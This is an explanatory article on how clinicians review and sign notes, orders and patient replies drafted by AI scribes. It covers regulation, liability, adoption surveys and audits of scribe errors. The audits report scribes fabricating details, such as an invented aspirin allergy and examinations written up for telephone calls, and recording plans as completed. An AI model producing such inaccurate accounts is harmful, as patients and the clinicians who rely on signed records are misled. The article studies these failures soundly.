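# Clinician oversight of clinical AI: checking and signing AI-drafted notes and orders, and choosing the tools

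## What clinical AI drafts and where the clinician comes in

Clinician oversight of clinical AI means that a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional approves what software has drafted before it takes effect in a patient's care. The software drafts consultation notes, orders for drugs and tests, and replies to patients' messages. Each of these is an AI draft, with no standing in the medical record until a clinician signs it.

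The most widespread of these tools is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is appealing because typing notes takes clinicians so much time. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an estimate that clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour of direct clinical time.

### One consultation, from microphone to record

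The following visit is invented but ordinary. A 58-year-old woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has had a dry cough for six weeks. Her doctor suspects the lisinopril, which often causes such a cough, and replaces it with losartan. He wants a blood test in two weeks. Her husband has come with her and talks a lot.

The doctor first tells the patient about the recording and asks whether she agrees. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, a guide to using these tools compliantly, lists consent as the first of six steps and advises clinicians to record it in the note. The doctor then opens an app. At the American university health system studied in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, physicians reached the scribe, made by Abridge, through the mobile app of the hospital's electronic health record on an iPhone or iPad. Physicians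 chose whether to use it, and those who did had to watch an 11-minute training video.

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on these tools, describes what happens next. A microphone captures the conversation, and speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript and separates the speakers (diarisation). Separating them correctly matters because if the husband says he stopped taking his own tablets last year and the software attributes this to his wife, the note may record that she has stopped her treatment.

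Transcripts go wrong in smaller ways too. Professional human transcribers get about 6% of words wrong, and the best systems now do better than that on some material, but an average error rate doesn't show which words were wrong. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test on dictated orthodontic records in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems also often drop or mistranscribe sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". When the doctor asks the patient whether her lips or face have ever swollen, which affects whether losartan is safe for her, she may answer only "uh-uh".

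A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one word after another, then writes the draft note from the transcript. Some products also give it material from the patient's existing record. The draft usually includes the history of the complaint, a review of symptoms, the examination, and the reasoning behind the plan. Writing it requires deciding what in fifteen minutes of talk is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out, whereas transcription aims to reproduce what people said. The doctor used to make that selection while typing, but with an AI scribe the software makes it first and the doctor sees the result.

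When the software selects what goes in the note, it can leave out something relevant or include something irrelevant. UTHealth Houston's guide says that the software captures everything and only gives priority to what looks medical, though many clinicians believe it stops listening when the talk turns to children or holidays. In the guide's example, a patient says that the family has been exhausted with the kids lately, and the draft reads "patient reports fatigue and increased stress at home", which would not seem odd to anyone who hadn't been in the room.

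In one comparison of products that O'Kane and colleagues cite, the draft was ready about a minute after a 15-minute encounter. *Beyond human ears* explains that some products work during the visit and others process the recording afterwards, and that some write directly into the health record while others require the clinician to copy the text over. Copying by hand adds a small risk that text ends up in the wrong place or the wrong patient's chart.

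*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper from the Cleveland Clinic, describes a draft for the clinician to "review, edit, and sign". UTHealth Houston tells clinicians to read the entire note, correct it, remove anything fabricated, and make sure it supports the medical need for the services billed. Once the clinician signs, the record system locks the note and keeps an audit trail of who did what and when.

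Some tools never store the audio recording, and O'Kane and colleagues consider automatic deletion of recordings and transcripts preferable where appropriate. Not keeping these records protects the patient's privacy, but it also removes the best evidence for checking the note. A doctor who signs in the evening then has only memory to rely on.

### What others take the signed note to be

Everyone who reads the note later takes it as the doctor's own account of what the patient reported, what he found and what he decided, not as a machine's draft. That includes the emergency physician who sees her in a month, the pharmacist who queries the new prescription and the colleague who covers the practice in August. They have no reason to check the account, and usually no way to.

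The people who bill for the visit use the note as proof of work. They or the clinician derive codes from it, and the insurer pays based on those codes. According to UTHealth Houston, it makes essentially no difference to payers whether a scribe was used, as long as the documentation reflects what took place on that date. If the software fills in an examination from a template and the doctor never performed it, the insurer is charged for work that nobody did.

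In a US court, the note usually enters evidence as a business record, under an exception to the hearsay rule for documents that an organisation makes routinely and close to the time of the events. Either side may dispute its contents. But the doctor adopted the whole note by signing it, and the signature carries legal duties, so it would be awkward for him to argue years later that the software wrote the disputed part.

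### Orders and replies

Software can also draft orders from the same conversation. The doctor said aloud that he was stopping lisinopril, starting losartan and sending the patient for a blood test, and each of these can become a pended order, which stays in the record system and takes effect only when an authorised clinician signs it. Shiv Rao, the founder of Abridge, described the ambition to The Infinite Loop by Nebius, in *The doctor’s AI will see you now*: "we can hear your orders, so we can place your prescriptions". This is a seller's account in a technology company's magazine, and it is unclear how many clinicians already work this way. The main national survey of American hospitals asks about 16 uses of AI but not about drafting orders.

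A mistake in an order can cause harm sooner than a mistake in a note. A faulty sentence in a note does harm when somebody later reads it and relies on it, which may take months or never happen. A signed order goes to a pharmacy or a laboratory, and people act on it the same day. Cancelling the order does not undo a dose the patient has already swallowed. But an order is short, consisting of a drug, a dose, a route and a frequency, so the doctor who has just made the decision can check the order against it in seconds, if he actually does so. A pharmacist or nurse may also catch the mistake before it reaches the patient.

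A reply to a patient's message has no such second check. Suppose this patient writes through the hospital's online portal a week later that she still coughs and feels dizzy on the new tablets. The software drafts an answer, and the doctor or a nurse edits and sends it. The patient will probably do what it tells her, and as a layperson she cannot easily see if it overlooks her kidney disease or answers a different question. Some messages go out without any clinician's approval. PYMNTS reports in *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* that California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read.

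### Reading, verifying and signing

Several terms for the clinician's part have different meanings, though people in the field use them interchangeably. In authentication, the responsible clinician adopts an entry in the record as their own, usually with an electronic signature that includes the date and time. An attestation is an explicit statement, such as a clinician's statement that she reviewed a draft or a vendor's statement that its product meets a requirement. In a typical attestation for notes, from UTHealth Houston, the clinician declares that she "personally performed the services described" and has "reviewed and verified" the documentation. A record system can insert that sentence into every note automatically, so its presence is weak evidence that the clinician did these things for a particular note.

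"Human in the loop" is a looser phrase, common in policy documents and sales material. It means that an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. The phrase applies regardless of how much the person looked at, knew or had time for.

These terms cover three different activities. Reading a draft can expose a contradiction, a garbled drug name or an implausible dose. Verifying means comparing the draft with what happened, using the clinician's memory of the visit, the transcript if one still exists, the examination and the list of medicines. Signing means approving the draft, which takes a click. A clinician can read the sentence about fatigue and stress at home carefully and still miss the error, because only someone who remembers the remark about the kids would notice it. Omissions are even harder to catch by reading, because the draft contains no trace of what the software left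 out, such as the swelling that the patient mentioned.

Record systems log the signature and its time but don't directly record whether anyone verified the draft. An auditor can infer something from how quickly the clinician signed, and UTHealth Houston lists metadata showing rapid sign-off among the compliance risks. Verification also takes time, though the tools are sold on the promise of saving it. O'Kane and colleagues report simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half a day for twenty visits.

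### How far the tools have spread

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals to a national survey conducted from April to October 2025. Ambient documentation was the most common use of AI, at 73% of hospitals, while 42% used AI to generate patient-portal messages and 34% to write discharge summaries for patients. The share using any generative AI rose from 32% a year earlier to 77%.

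Those figures count hospitals, so a hospital with a scribe in one clinic counts the same as one with a scribe in every room. A separate study, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found ambient tools at 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals that used the Epic record system in June 2025. It included health systems still installing a tool, and three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations. Clinicians may use a tool for only a minority of visits even when they have access to it. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that a large academic health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025, and that by the end of March clinicians used it for only 20.1% of visit notes.

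Surveys of doctors give lower and more varied numbers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February and found that 72% had at least one use for AI in their practice. Its headline figure of 81% using AI professionally also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered, so the label the survey later uses, "awareness or use", is the accurate one. The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%. Documentation came next, with 30% using AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes and 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 19% used it to draft replies to patients.

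The physician network Doximity found that 29% of the members it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation, up from 20% the previous spring. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of clinicians in which 50% of primary care doctors had used AI to write notes. So perhaps three to five in ten American doctors now have AI draft some of their notes, depending on the specialty and how the question is asked. British estimates differ even more. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners were using scribes in August 2025, whereas *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 were using them and another 23% had used one in the past. Growth may explain some of that gap, but the two teams also surveyed different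 samples.

PYMNTS reports that Abridge alone handles more than 100 million conversations a year. If one draft in a thousand contained a serious error, clinicians would have more than 100,000 such drafts to catch each year.

### The people involved, and two questions

The clinician who signs the draft is responsible for it. Nurses, pharmacists, colleagues and coders who weren't in the room then rely on it. The vendor designs the software and so decides what the reviewer sees, such as a note on its own or a note with each sentence linked to the transcript.

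Patients supply the conversation that the software drafts from and bear the consequences, often without knowing that software is involved. In a Pew Research Center poll of June 2026 that CBS News covered in *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, 46% of adults did not know whether anyone had ever used AI in their care. Thompson reports that 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it, and 9% would want such decisions without a doctor's review. The question was about decisions, which are weightier than notes, but the answers show how heavily patients' acceptance of AI depends on the doctor's review.

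Administrators buy the tools. Rao told The Infinite Loop by Nebius that selling to a large medical group means persuading the chief medical officer, who asks what the product solves for clinicians, the chief financial officer, who looks at the bottom line, and the chief information officer, who wants privacy, security and a supplier that will last. In Rao's account, only the chief medical officer represents the doctors who will sign the drafts, though most physicians say they want to be consulted. Sometimes there may be little left to choose. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals that generate portal messages with AI got the tool solely from the company that supplies their record system.

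The first question is what a clinician has to do with a draft, and how much time and what evidence they need, before other people can rely on their signature. The second is who should choose the product, because that choice also determines how many errors reach the reviewer and how hard they are to see.

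## What a clinician's signature on an AI draft means

In the United States, the basic rule on authenticating medical record entries is a federal regulation, 42 CFR 482.24. Hospitals must comply with it to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. eCFR's *Condition of participation*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text as of July 2021. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade magazine, was still applying the regulation to AI scribes in February 2026.

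Every entry in a patient's record must be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated. Only the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service may authenticate it. For the woman with the cough, that person is her doctor, and neither a practice manager nor the vendor can sign in his place. The hospital must also keep accurate records, complete them promptly and use a system that identifies the author of each entry.

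The regulation applies to an entry however it was written, so the same sentence covers notes typed by a doctor and notes drafted by software. It dates from 1986, and the latest amendment in the 2021 text is from May 2020, before hospitals had scribes built on large language models. It doesn't define what the signer has to do before signing, such as how carefully to read the entry or what to compare it with.

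The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, goes a little further in its guidance for hospital inspectors. CMS rejects "auto-authentication", in which a practitioner authenticates an entry that he cannot review, for example because nobody has transcribed it yet. A hospital may not treat silence as approval either, so an AI scribe that files each note unless the doctor objects by a deadline would break the rule. When one practitioner authenticates another's order, he takes responsibility for it as complete, accurate and final. But CMS wrote this guidance with dictation in mind, and a doctor who opens a note and signs it two seconds later seems to satisfy it, because he could have reviewed the entry and the system can prove that he signed.

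### What Medicare requires before it pays

CMS has separate signature rules for deciding whether to pay a claim, set out in its *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024) and in effect since January 2025. A practitioner who signs a note that a human scribe wrote affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided". CMS requires the same affirmation when a practitioner uses AI "to capture the transcription of medical record entries".

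That wording describes only part of what an ambient scribe does. The software also selects what to include and composes the note, and CMS has no separate standard for checking the selection. "Adequately" is also a weak requirement, because a note can document a visit well enough to justify the bill and still leave out the swollen lips that the next doctor needs to know about.

The record may not show that software was involved. CMS's fact sheet *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) tells practitioners that they need not document who transcribed an entry. CMS updated the fact sheet in July 2025. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, the new version clarifies that records transcribed by AI or dictation software need a practitioner's signature, but this requirement doesn't cover how the practitioner checks the record.

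Medicare's payment rules are looser than the hospital regulation on dates. If no other rule requires a dated signature, a claims reviewer may infer the date from the surrounding entries. In CMS's example, an undated physician's note appears between a physiotherapy note and a nursing note, both dated 4 October, and the reviewer should conclude that the physician also saw the patient that day. A missing signature is harder to fix. The practitioner can't add one after the short delay that transcription takes, though CMS accepts a signed attestation for a note, but not for an order.

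The attestation that CMS suggests commits the practitioner to more than an ordinary signature does. The practitioner declares that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and acknowledges possible civil or criminal liability for falsifying or concealing a material fact. Only the author of the entry may make this declaration, so a colleague from the same practice may not make it instead. If software wrote the whole entry, only the clinician who adopted it could count as its author.

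In practice, Medicare's checks are mostly formal. CGS Medicare's *CERT Signature Errors on the Rise* (2025), a notice from a company that processes Medicare claims, reports that more claims are being denied because signatures are missing, illegible or undated. A clinician who signs every AI draft on time without reading it would avoid all three problems. CMS also tells its claims reviewers not to deny payment solely because a hospital has broken a condition of participation, such as the medical records rule. The reviewers refer those violations to others instead.

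### Professional and state rules

The bodies that license doctors state the duty more broadly. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing boards, adopted guidance on AI in clinical practice. According to *Using AI medical scribes*, published in July 2025 by the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, the guidance says that physicians remain fully responsible for everything in the record, regardless of how it was generated, and discourages automatic signatures on AI-generated content. The guidance is not law, and each state board decides what to do with it, but a board can cite it when disciplining a doctor, and so can an expert witness when testifying.

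Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it according to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell their patients that they use it. Because the review requirement applies to diagnostic use, it is unclear whether it covers a scribe that only writes up a conversation. It more plausibly covers scribes that also suggest diagnoses or recommend tests. TMLT treats these features as an additional risk because it may be unclear afterwards which suggestions came from the software.

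The Texas board's existing rules also limit how a doctor can correct a note after signing it. He can delete a wrong sentence before he signs, but TMLT explains that any later correction must show its date and author and leave the original text legible, so the mistake stays in the record permanently.

The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Manitoba, which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, published advice on AI in 2024. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), the version on the college's website in August 2026 requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the patient's record, and warns them about complacency. The Medical Council of New Zealand told doctors in March 2026 that their registration and practising certificate cannot be transferred to an AI system.

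Although "verify and validate" sounds more demanding than "review", Atiku points out that Manitoba's doctors still have to decide whether to check the draft against their memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's confirmation. Each check would catch different errors. A doctor working from memory can recognise a wrong drug, but may not notice that a symptom he has forgotten is missing.

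### The drafting fiction

Manitoba's advice is one of 74 official English-language documents that Atiku analysed from governments, regulators, privacy commissioners and health services. He closed the search in May 2026. Only 13 of the documents dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written clinical records. The other 61 covered related subjects such as medical devices, procurement and professional conduct, and he used them only where they plausibly governed scribes too.

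Atiku found that official bodies treat the machine's text as provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it, which he calls the "drafting fiction". Treating it this way lets them fit a new kind of software into existing rules on records and professional duty. He means a fiction in the legal sense, a convention that settles who is responsible for what, not that anyone is lying. The official bodies do not use the term themselves.

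The 13 documents about scribes agree most strongly on verification, but they differ on its purpose. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete", which makes verification part of authorship. Ontario's privacy commissioner also says someone must review the text before it enters the record, but puts more of the burden on the software, which should flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, simply promises patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes".

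The documents also differ on what a reviewer should look for. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and confusion between "medication" and "mediation". A Welsh health board worries that the software may turn "does" into "does not". NHS England warns that clinicians may rely on the tool too much. A doctor who scans a note for strange words could address one of these concerns and miss the others, since a reversed negative looks normal on the page.

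Atiku calls verification an unstable safeguard because the software changes and the reviewer's vigilance varies with habit and workload. On software changes, he relies on a testing report from an NHS centre in south-west England, which found errors in summaries from every product it tested. It also found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time", because they regularly update the underlying algorithms. A doctor who learned in spring which mistakes a scribe tends to make may be looking for the wrong ones by autumn. On vigilance, he cites earlier research on automation bias in clinical decision support and the warnings in the documents themselves.

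This is reasonable, but the study can't show how often verification fails, because Atiku read policies and did not observe anyone reviewing notes. He also coded the documents alone. On a second check against the sources, he threw out 344 of his 714 original code assignments, which makes the final version more credible but suggests the categories were not obvious. He excluded professional associations such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners because they have no regulatory authority, but their documents may contain some of the practical advice he finds missing.

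His main complaint holds despite these limits. The duty to review is clear, but few of the documents about scribes state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time, so clinicians mostly have to work that out themselves.

### A wrong drug in a signed note

A malpractice claim shows the consequences most clearly. Suppose the draft of the woman's note swaps her two drugs, recording that losartan was stopped and lisinopril started. The prescription is correct, and she goes home with losartan. Her doctor signs the note that evening. A month later a hospital admits her with pneumonia, and a doctor there reads the note and prescribes lisinopril. After her discharge she takes it together with the losartan she still has at home. She already has kidney disease, and the combination can raise potassium dangerously and damage the kidneys. She is soon back in hospital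 with kidney failure.

To win damages from the first doctor in an American court, the patient would generally have to prove duty, breach, causation and harm, though the details vary by state. Duty would hardly be in dispute, because a doctor owes reasonable care to any patient he treats. That includes keeping a record that other clinicians can safely use, even if he did not type the note himself.

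The two sides would mainly dispute breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and each would normally call medical experts on it. Her lawyer would argue that a careful doctor reads the plan before signing it, and that this doctor would have recognised the mistake immediately because he had chosen the drug himself that day. The lawyer could cite the Federation's guidance, the hospital's own policy and TMLT's advice to set aside time each day for checking. An audit trail showing that he signed within seconds would help her case. An automatically inserted statement that he had "reviewed and verified" the note might also help, if the evidence suggests that he hadn't.

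He would have a better defence if the error were harder to see, for example if the software had left one of nine symptoms out of the note on a long, rambling visit. A careful doctor might miss that too, and negligence law requires reasonable care, not a perfect record. A doctor can therefore be "fully responsible" for a note, as the Federation puts it, without being liable for every mistake in it. A licensing board can hold him to account for the whole record, while a court would ask whether he should have caught this mistake.

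If the vendor has deleted the recording, she can't play the passage in which he said "losartan", and he can't prove that the software got it wrong. In this case the pharmacy's records would show what he prescribed. But if she says she mentioned a symptom that the note omits, her word may be the only evidence against the signed note.

She must also show that the note caused the injury. The hospital doctor may have had an old medication list that still included lisinopril, in which case he might have prescribed it anyway. He could also have asked her what she was taking, or called the pharmacy. If he was careless not to, he and his hospital may share the blame. This would not normally excuse the first doctor, because it is foreseeable that other clinicians will rely on a signed note.

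The harm in this case is clear. But if a pharmacist had noticed the duplication and called, the patient would not have been injured and would have had no malpractice claim, even though the note would have been just as wrong. Malpractice law deals with only the small share of bad notes that hurt someone who then sues. It gives clinicians a reason to be careful, but malpractice claims are a poor measure of how many errors they sign.

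### What courts have decided, and what contracts say

American appellate courts do not appear to have ruled yet on who pays when a clinician signs an AI draft containing an error like this one. In 2025, TMLT, a malpractice insurer, still listed "Who is legally responsible for the AI-generated content?" among the questions for doctors to consider. It based its answer on the Federation's guidance, not on a court judgment. Cases take years and most malpractice claims are settled or dropped, so there may be no ruling for some time.

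Courts have long held that negligence law applies to a doctor's records, and that an employer normally answers for its employees' negligence at work. A doctor who signs a document without reading it can't expect much sympathy from a court. Courts have yet to settle how much review is reasonable for an AI draft, and whether a doctor who knows that a tool often makes mistakes has to check it more closely. They also have to decide whether an AI scribe counts as a product under liability law. If it does, an injured patient may be able to sue the maker over a defect without proving that the maker was careless.

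The employer can also be liable in its own right, for example if a hospital bought a poorly tested tool, left no time for review or ignored complaints about wrong drugs. But many American doctors are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital responsible for the doctors' own actions. Atiku reports that the NHS testing centre in England summarised the national position as placing liability for a non-compliant tool on the organisation that deploys it or on the individual user, without listing the vendor.

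Vendors usually try to keep it that way by contract. Their terms typically disclaim any promise of accuracy and describe the output as a draft that a clinician must review. They often cap the vendor's liability, for instance at a year's fees. Vendors more often promise to cover a customer's losses from data breaches than from clinical errors. Large hospital systems can negotiate better terms than a three-doctor practice. Atiku notes that Ontario's privacy commissioner tells buyers to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since healthcare is usually one.

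These clauses divide costs between the hospital and the vendor. They don't bind the patient, who didn't sign the contract and can still sue the vendor if her state's law allows it. But they can prevent a hospital that has paid her damages from recovering much from the vendor whose software made the mistake.

### Whether the signer should carry the risk

One view is that the signer must be responsible for the note because only the signer was there. Neither the vendor's engineers nor the manager who bought the tool can know which drug the doctor chose. If someone else were liable for the doctor's mistakes, the doctor would have less reason to look for them. The arrangement is also familiar, since doctors have long signed for what typists and human scribes wrote, and CMS lets them rely on a medical student's visit notes if they review and verify them. It also lets an injured patient identify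 the person responsible without first learning how the software works.

A doctor's memory of a visit fades over the day. After twenty visits, with the recording possibly gone, he may be little better than a stranger at noticing that a symptom is missing from the note. The comparison with a typist is also weaker than it looks. Dictation errors often look like errors, whereas a language model, as Atiku observes, produces fluent and clinically plausible text whose mistakes may not stand out. A software update can also change the model overnight, which doesn't happen with a typist. The doctor's presence at the visit is therefore a good reason to make him check the note, but a weaker reason to make him bear full responsibility when a check fails.

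The opposite view is that the signature shifts a product's risk to a clinician who neither built nor chose it. The vendor determines how often drafts are wrong and what the reviewer can see, and the hospital picks the product and sets the length of appointments. Atiku warns that without time, suitable software and evidence of review, calling the text a draft may mainly make clinicians answer for errors that the system helped create. A vendor also has less financial reason to reduce its mistakes if its customers pay for them.

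Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that many clinicians can decline to use a scribe, and all of them can reject a draft and write their own note. Clinicians also get much of the benefit, since they type less. No vendor can protect a patient from a doctor who signs without reading, and a company whose notes are bad will presumably lose customers. This argument is much stronger where doctors are free to refuse the tool than where the hospital has already filled the time the scribe was supposed to save with extra patients.

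Shared responsibility seems fairer than either, with each party answering for what it could reasonably have prevented. The law already offers some support for this. Many states let a jury divide fault between defendants, and under CMS's rules on electronic signatures, both the individual and the provider are responsible for the authenticity of what they attest. In practice, though, a patient might face three defendants who blame each other, and she would need expert evidence about software she can't inspect. It would help her if the clinician and the hospital remained answerable to her first and then recovered the vendor's share from the vendor. The hospital would have to negotiate a contract that allows this.

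In the case of the swapped drugs, most of the fault would probably still lie with the doctor who signed the note, because he could have seen the mistake in a single line. Now suppose the vendor had updated the scribe in March, other doctors had been reporting swapped drugs since April, and neither the vendor nor the hospital had warned anyone. The doctor would have signed the same wrong note, but the vendor and the hospital would have known about a danger he didn't know about.

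## What goes wrong in AI-drafted notes

The doctor in the last example could have caught the swapped drugs at a glance, but many mistakes in AI drafts are harder to see. Researchers commonly sort the mistakes into four classes: omission, fabrication, wrong content and misplaced content. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used this scheme to audit three commercial AI scribes and found many examples.

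### Four kinds of error

An omission is clinically relevant information missing from the note. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis.

A fabrication adds something that nobody said or did. When a patient's name was inaudible on the recording, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

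Wrong content distorts something that was actually said. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose. The software can also infer something false from words it recognized correctly. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, described a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe inferred that she was a vegetarian.

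Misplaced content is correct but appears where readers won't look for it. In the case of the woman with the cough, her lip swelling might appear in a paragraph about her family while the allergy section is empty.

A few errors don't fit any class. One clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately corrected himself and chose a wrist brace. Two of the three AI scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. The splint wasn't invented, since he had mentioned it, but the notes presented a withdrawn suggestion as his decision.

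Someone who wasn't at the visit can catch some of these errors. One note gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C, which is impossible in a conscious patient. "Gemzar" looks odd to anyone who knows the drug, and a plan without a diagnosis is visibly incomplete. Anyone who reads the whole note can see misplaced content, although they may not realise that it belongs elsewhere.

Half a dose of paracetamol, however, looks like an ordinary prescription, and "vegetarian" looks like ordinary history. Only someone who remembers the visit or has the transcript could catch these errors, or most omissions.

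Even the transcript doesn't help with things nobody said aloud. Maxim Topaz, the lead author of *Beyond human ears*, told the medical publication Federal Practitioner that scribes miss examination findings that the clinician notices but doesn't narrate, according to an article on The Hospitalist's website. Fox and colleagues cite a test on simulated medication histories in which software with both visual and audio input made almost no omissions. With an audio-only scribe, a clinician who finds a rash and doesn't mention it has to add it to the note from memory.

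### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three AI scribes, labelled A, B and C. British clinicians had recorded 57 of the consultations with actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the remaining 40, and in 30 of those they deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

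An AI model then searched every note twelve times, once for each of eleven types of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. When they disagreed, a third model decided. Only 618 findings remained, and because several searches often found the same mistake, these represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

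Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified failure. The share ranged from 21.3% for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C, but this is not a fair ranking because Scribe A worked from written transcripts and the other two worked from audio.

The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medication. Some notes omitted the patient's allergy status even though the clinician had asked, the patient had answered and the same note recorded a prescription. Others named the wrong drug. Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, and the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart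 attack.

Two of the scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call the clinician said that this was the point for an examination but that it wasn't possible, yet the note has an examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribe had recorded what the patient reported as if the clinician had seen it, which would make a later reader trust it more. Fox and colleagues counted 42 such findings in ten consultations, but they can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations were remote.

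All three scribes sometimes recorded plans as completed. An ECG that the patient still had to book appeared as done, and a choice between two antibiotics appeared as two prescriptions. These errors are even more serious if the same software also prepares the orders.

The lower of the two headline figures, 24.8%, leaves out invented identities and dates. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so they sometimes made up a patient's name or sex. They also turned "yesterday" into a specific calendar date. A scribe connected to a hospital's record system would normally have the patient's identity and the visit date, so 24.8% is probably the fairer figure for most hospitals. But it is the right figure only if a record would have prevented all of those errors and no others. A connected scribe could still fill a gap with a plausible detail, instead of flagging it, when the record doesn't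 supply the information.

Neither percentage is an estimate for a real clinic, because the consultations were staged or scripted, and real ones are longer and messier. The result also depends on the mix of material, since 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings contained a failure, compared with 18.3% of the notes on the consultations with planted traps.

People checked only a small part of the work. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had mixed in 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, and the two clinicians accepted all of those too. Either the models threw out many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected mistake, and the study can't show which.

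The authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers conclude that scribes need more evaluation. They used none of Composo's commercial products in the study and published every prompt and finding, so others can repeat the method. They did not publish the notes because the scribes' terms of use restrict that.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

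The census has a second result that matters more for interpreting an error rate. Fox and colleagues had the stricter of their two models rejudge 1,295 of the candidate errors, from 115 notes, using the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if it was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of candidates the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

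The full panel found at least one failure in 27.8% of the notes in this sample, while the lenient reviewer found at least one in 96.5%. The lenient reviewer kept all 134 findings that the panel upheld and added 889 more. The choice of model also mattered, though less. Under the same strict instruction, the gentler model on its own flagged 54.8% of the notes.

Neither standard gives the true error rate. The strict one excludes harmless paraphrase and reasonable inference, but also some real mistakes. The lenient one counts a sentence under the wrong heading as an error even if it would harm nobody. A clinician deciding what to fix before signing works more like the lenient reviewer, while a manager worried about injuries may care more about the strict count.

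Vendors have seen the same effect in their own research. Fox and colleagues cite one that cut its rate of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating clinically reasonable inference as supported. Another reported that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

This helps to explain why published audits disagree so much about omissions. In the studies that Fox and colleagues compare, people reviewed the notes by their own standards:

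| Audit | What it tested | Omissions as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues (2024) | ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues (2025) | Two commercial scribes | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues (2025) | Five scribes | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | 23.1% |

The last row does not show that omissions have become rare. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A model can check an invented fact against the transcript, but deciding whether a note should have included something takes judgement, and the panel was told to reject anything debatable. It also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which explained ten of the 40 rejections the team examined. A pharmacist who reads only the allergy section would still miss an allergy recorded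 elsewhere. When the team instead counted notes with at least one omission, the rate was 15.4%, close to the 18% in a survey of physicians judging their own drafts.

Differences in measurement explain only part of the variation, because products also make different mistakes. When Biro and colleagues had the same reviewers judge two products by the same standard, the omission shares still differed by 29 percentage points.

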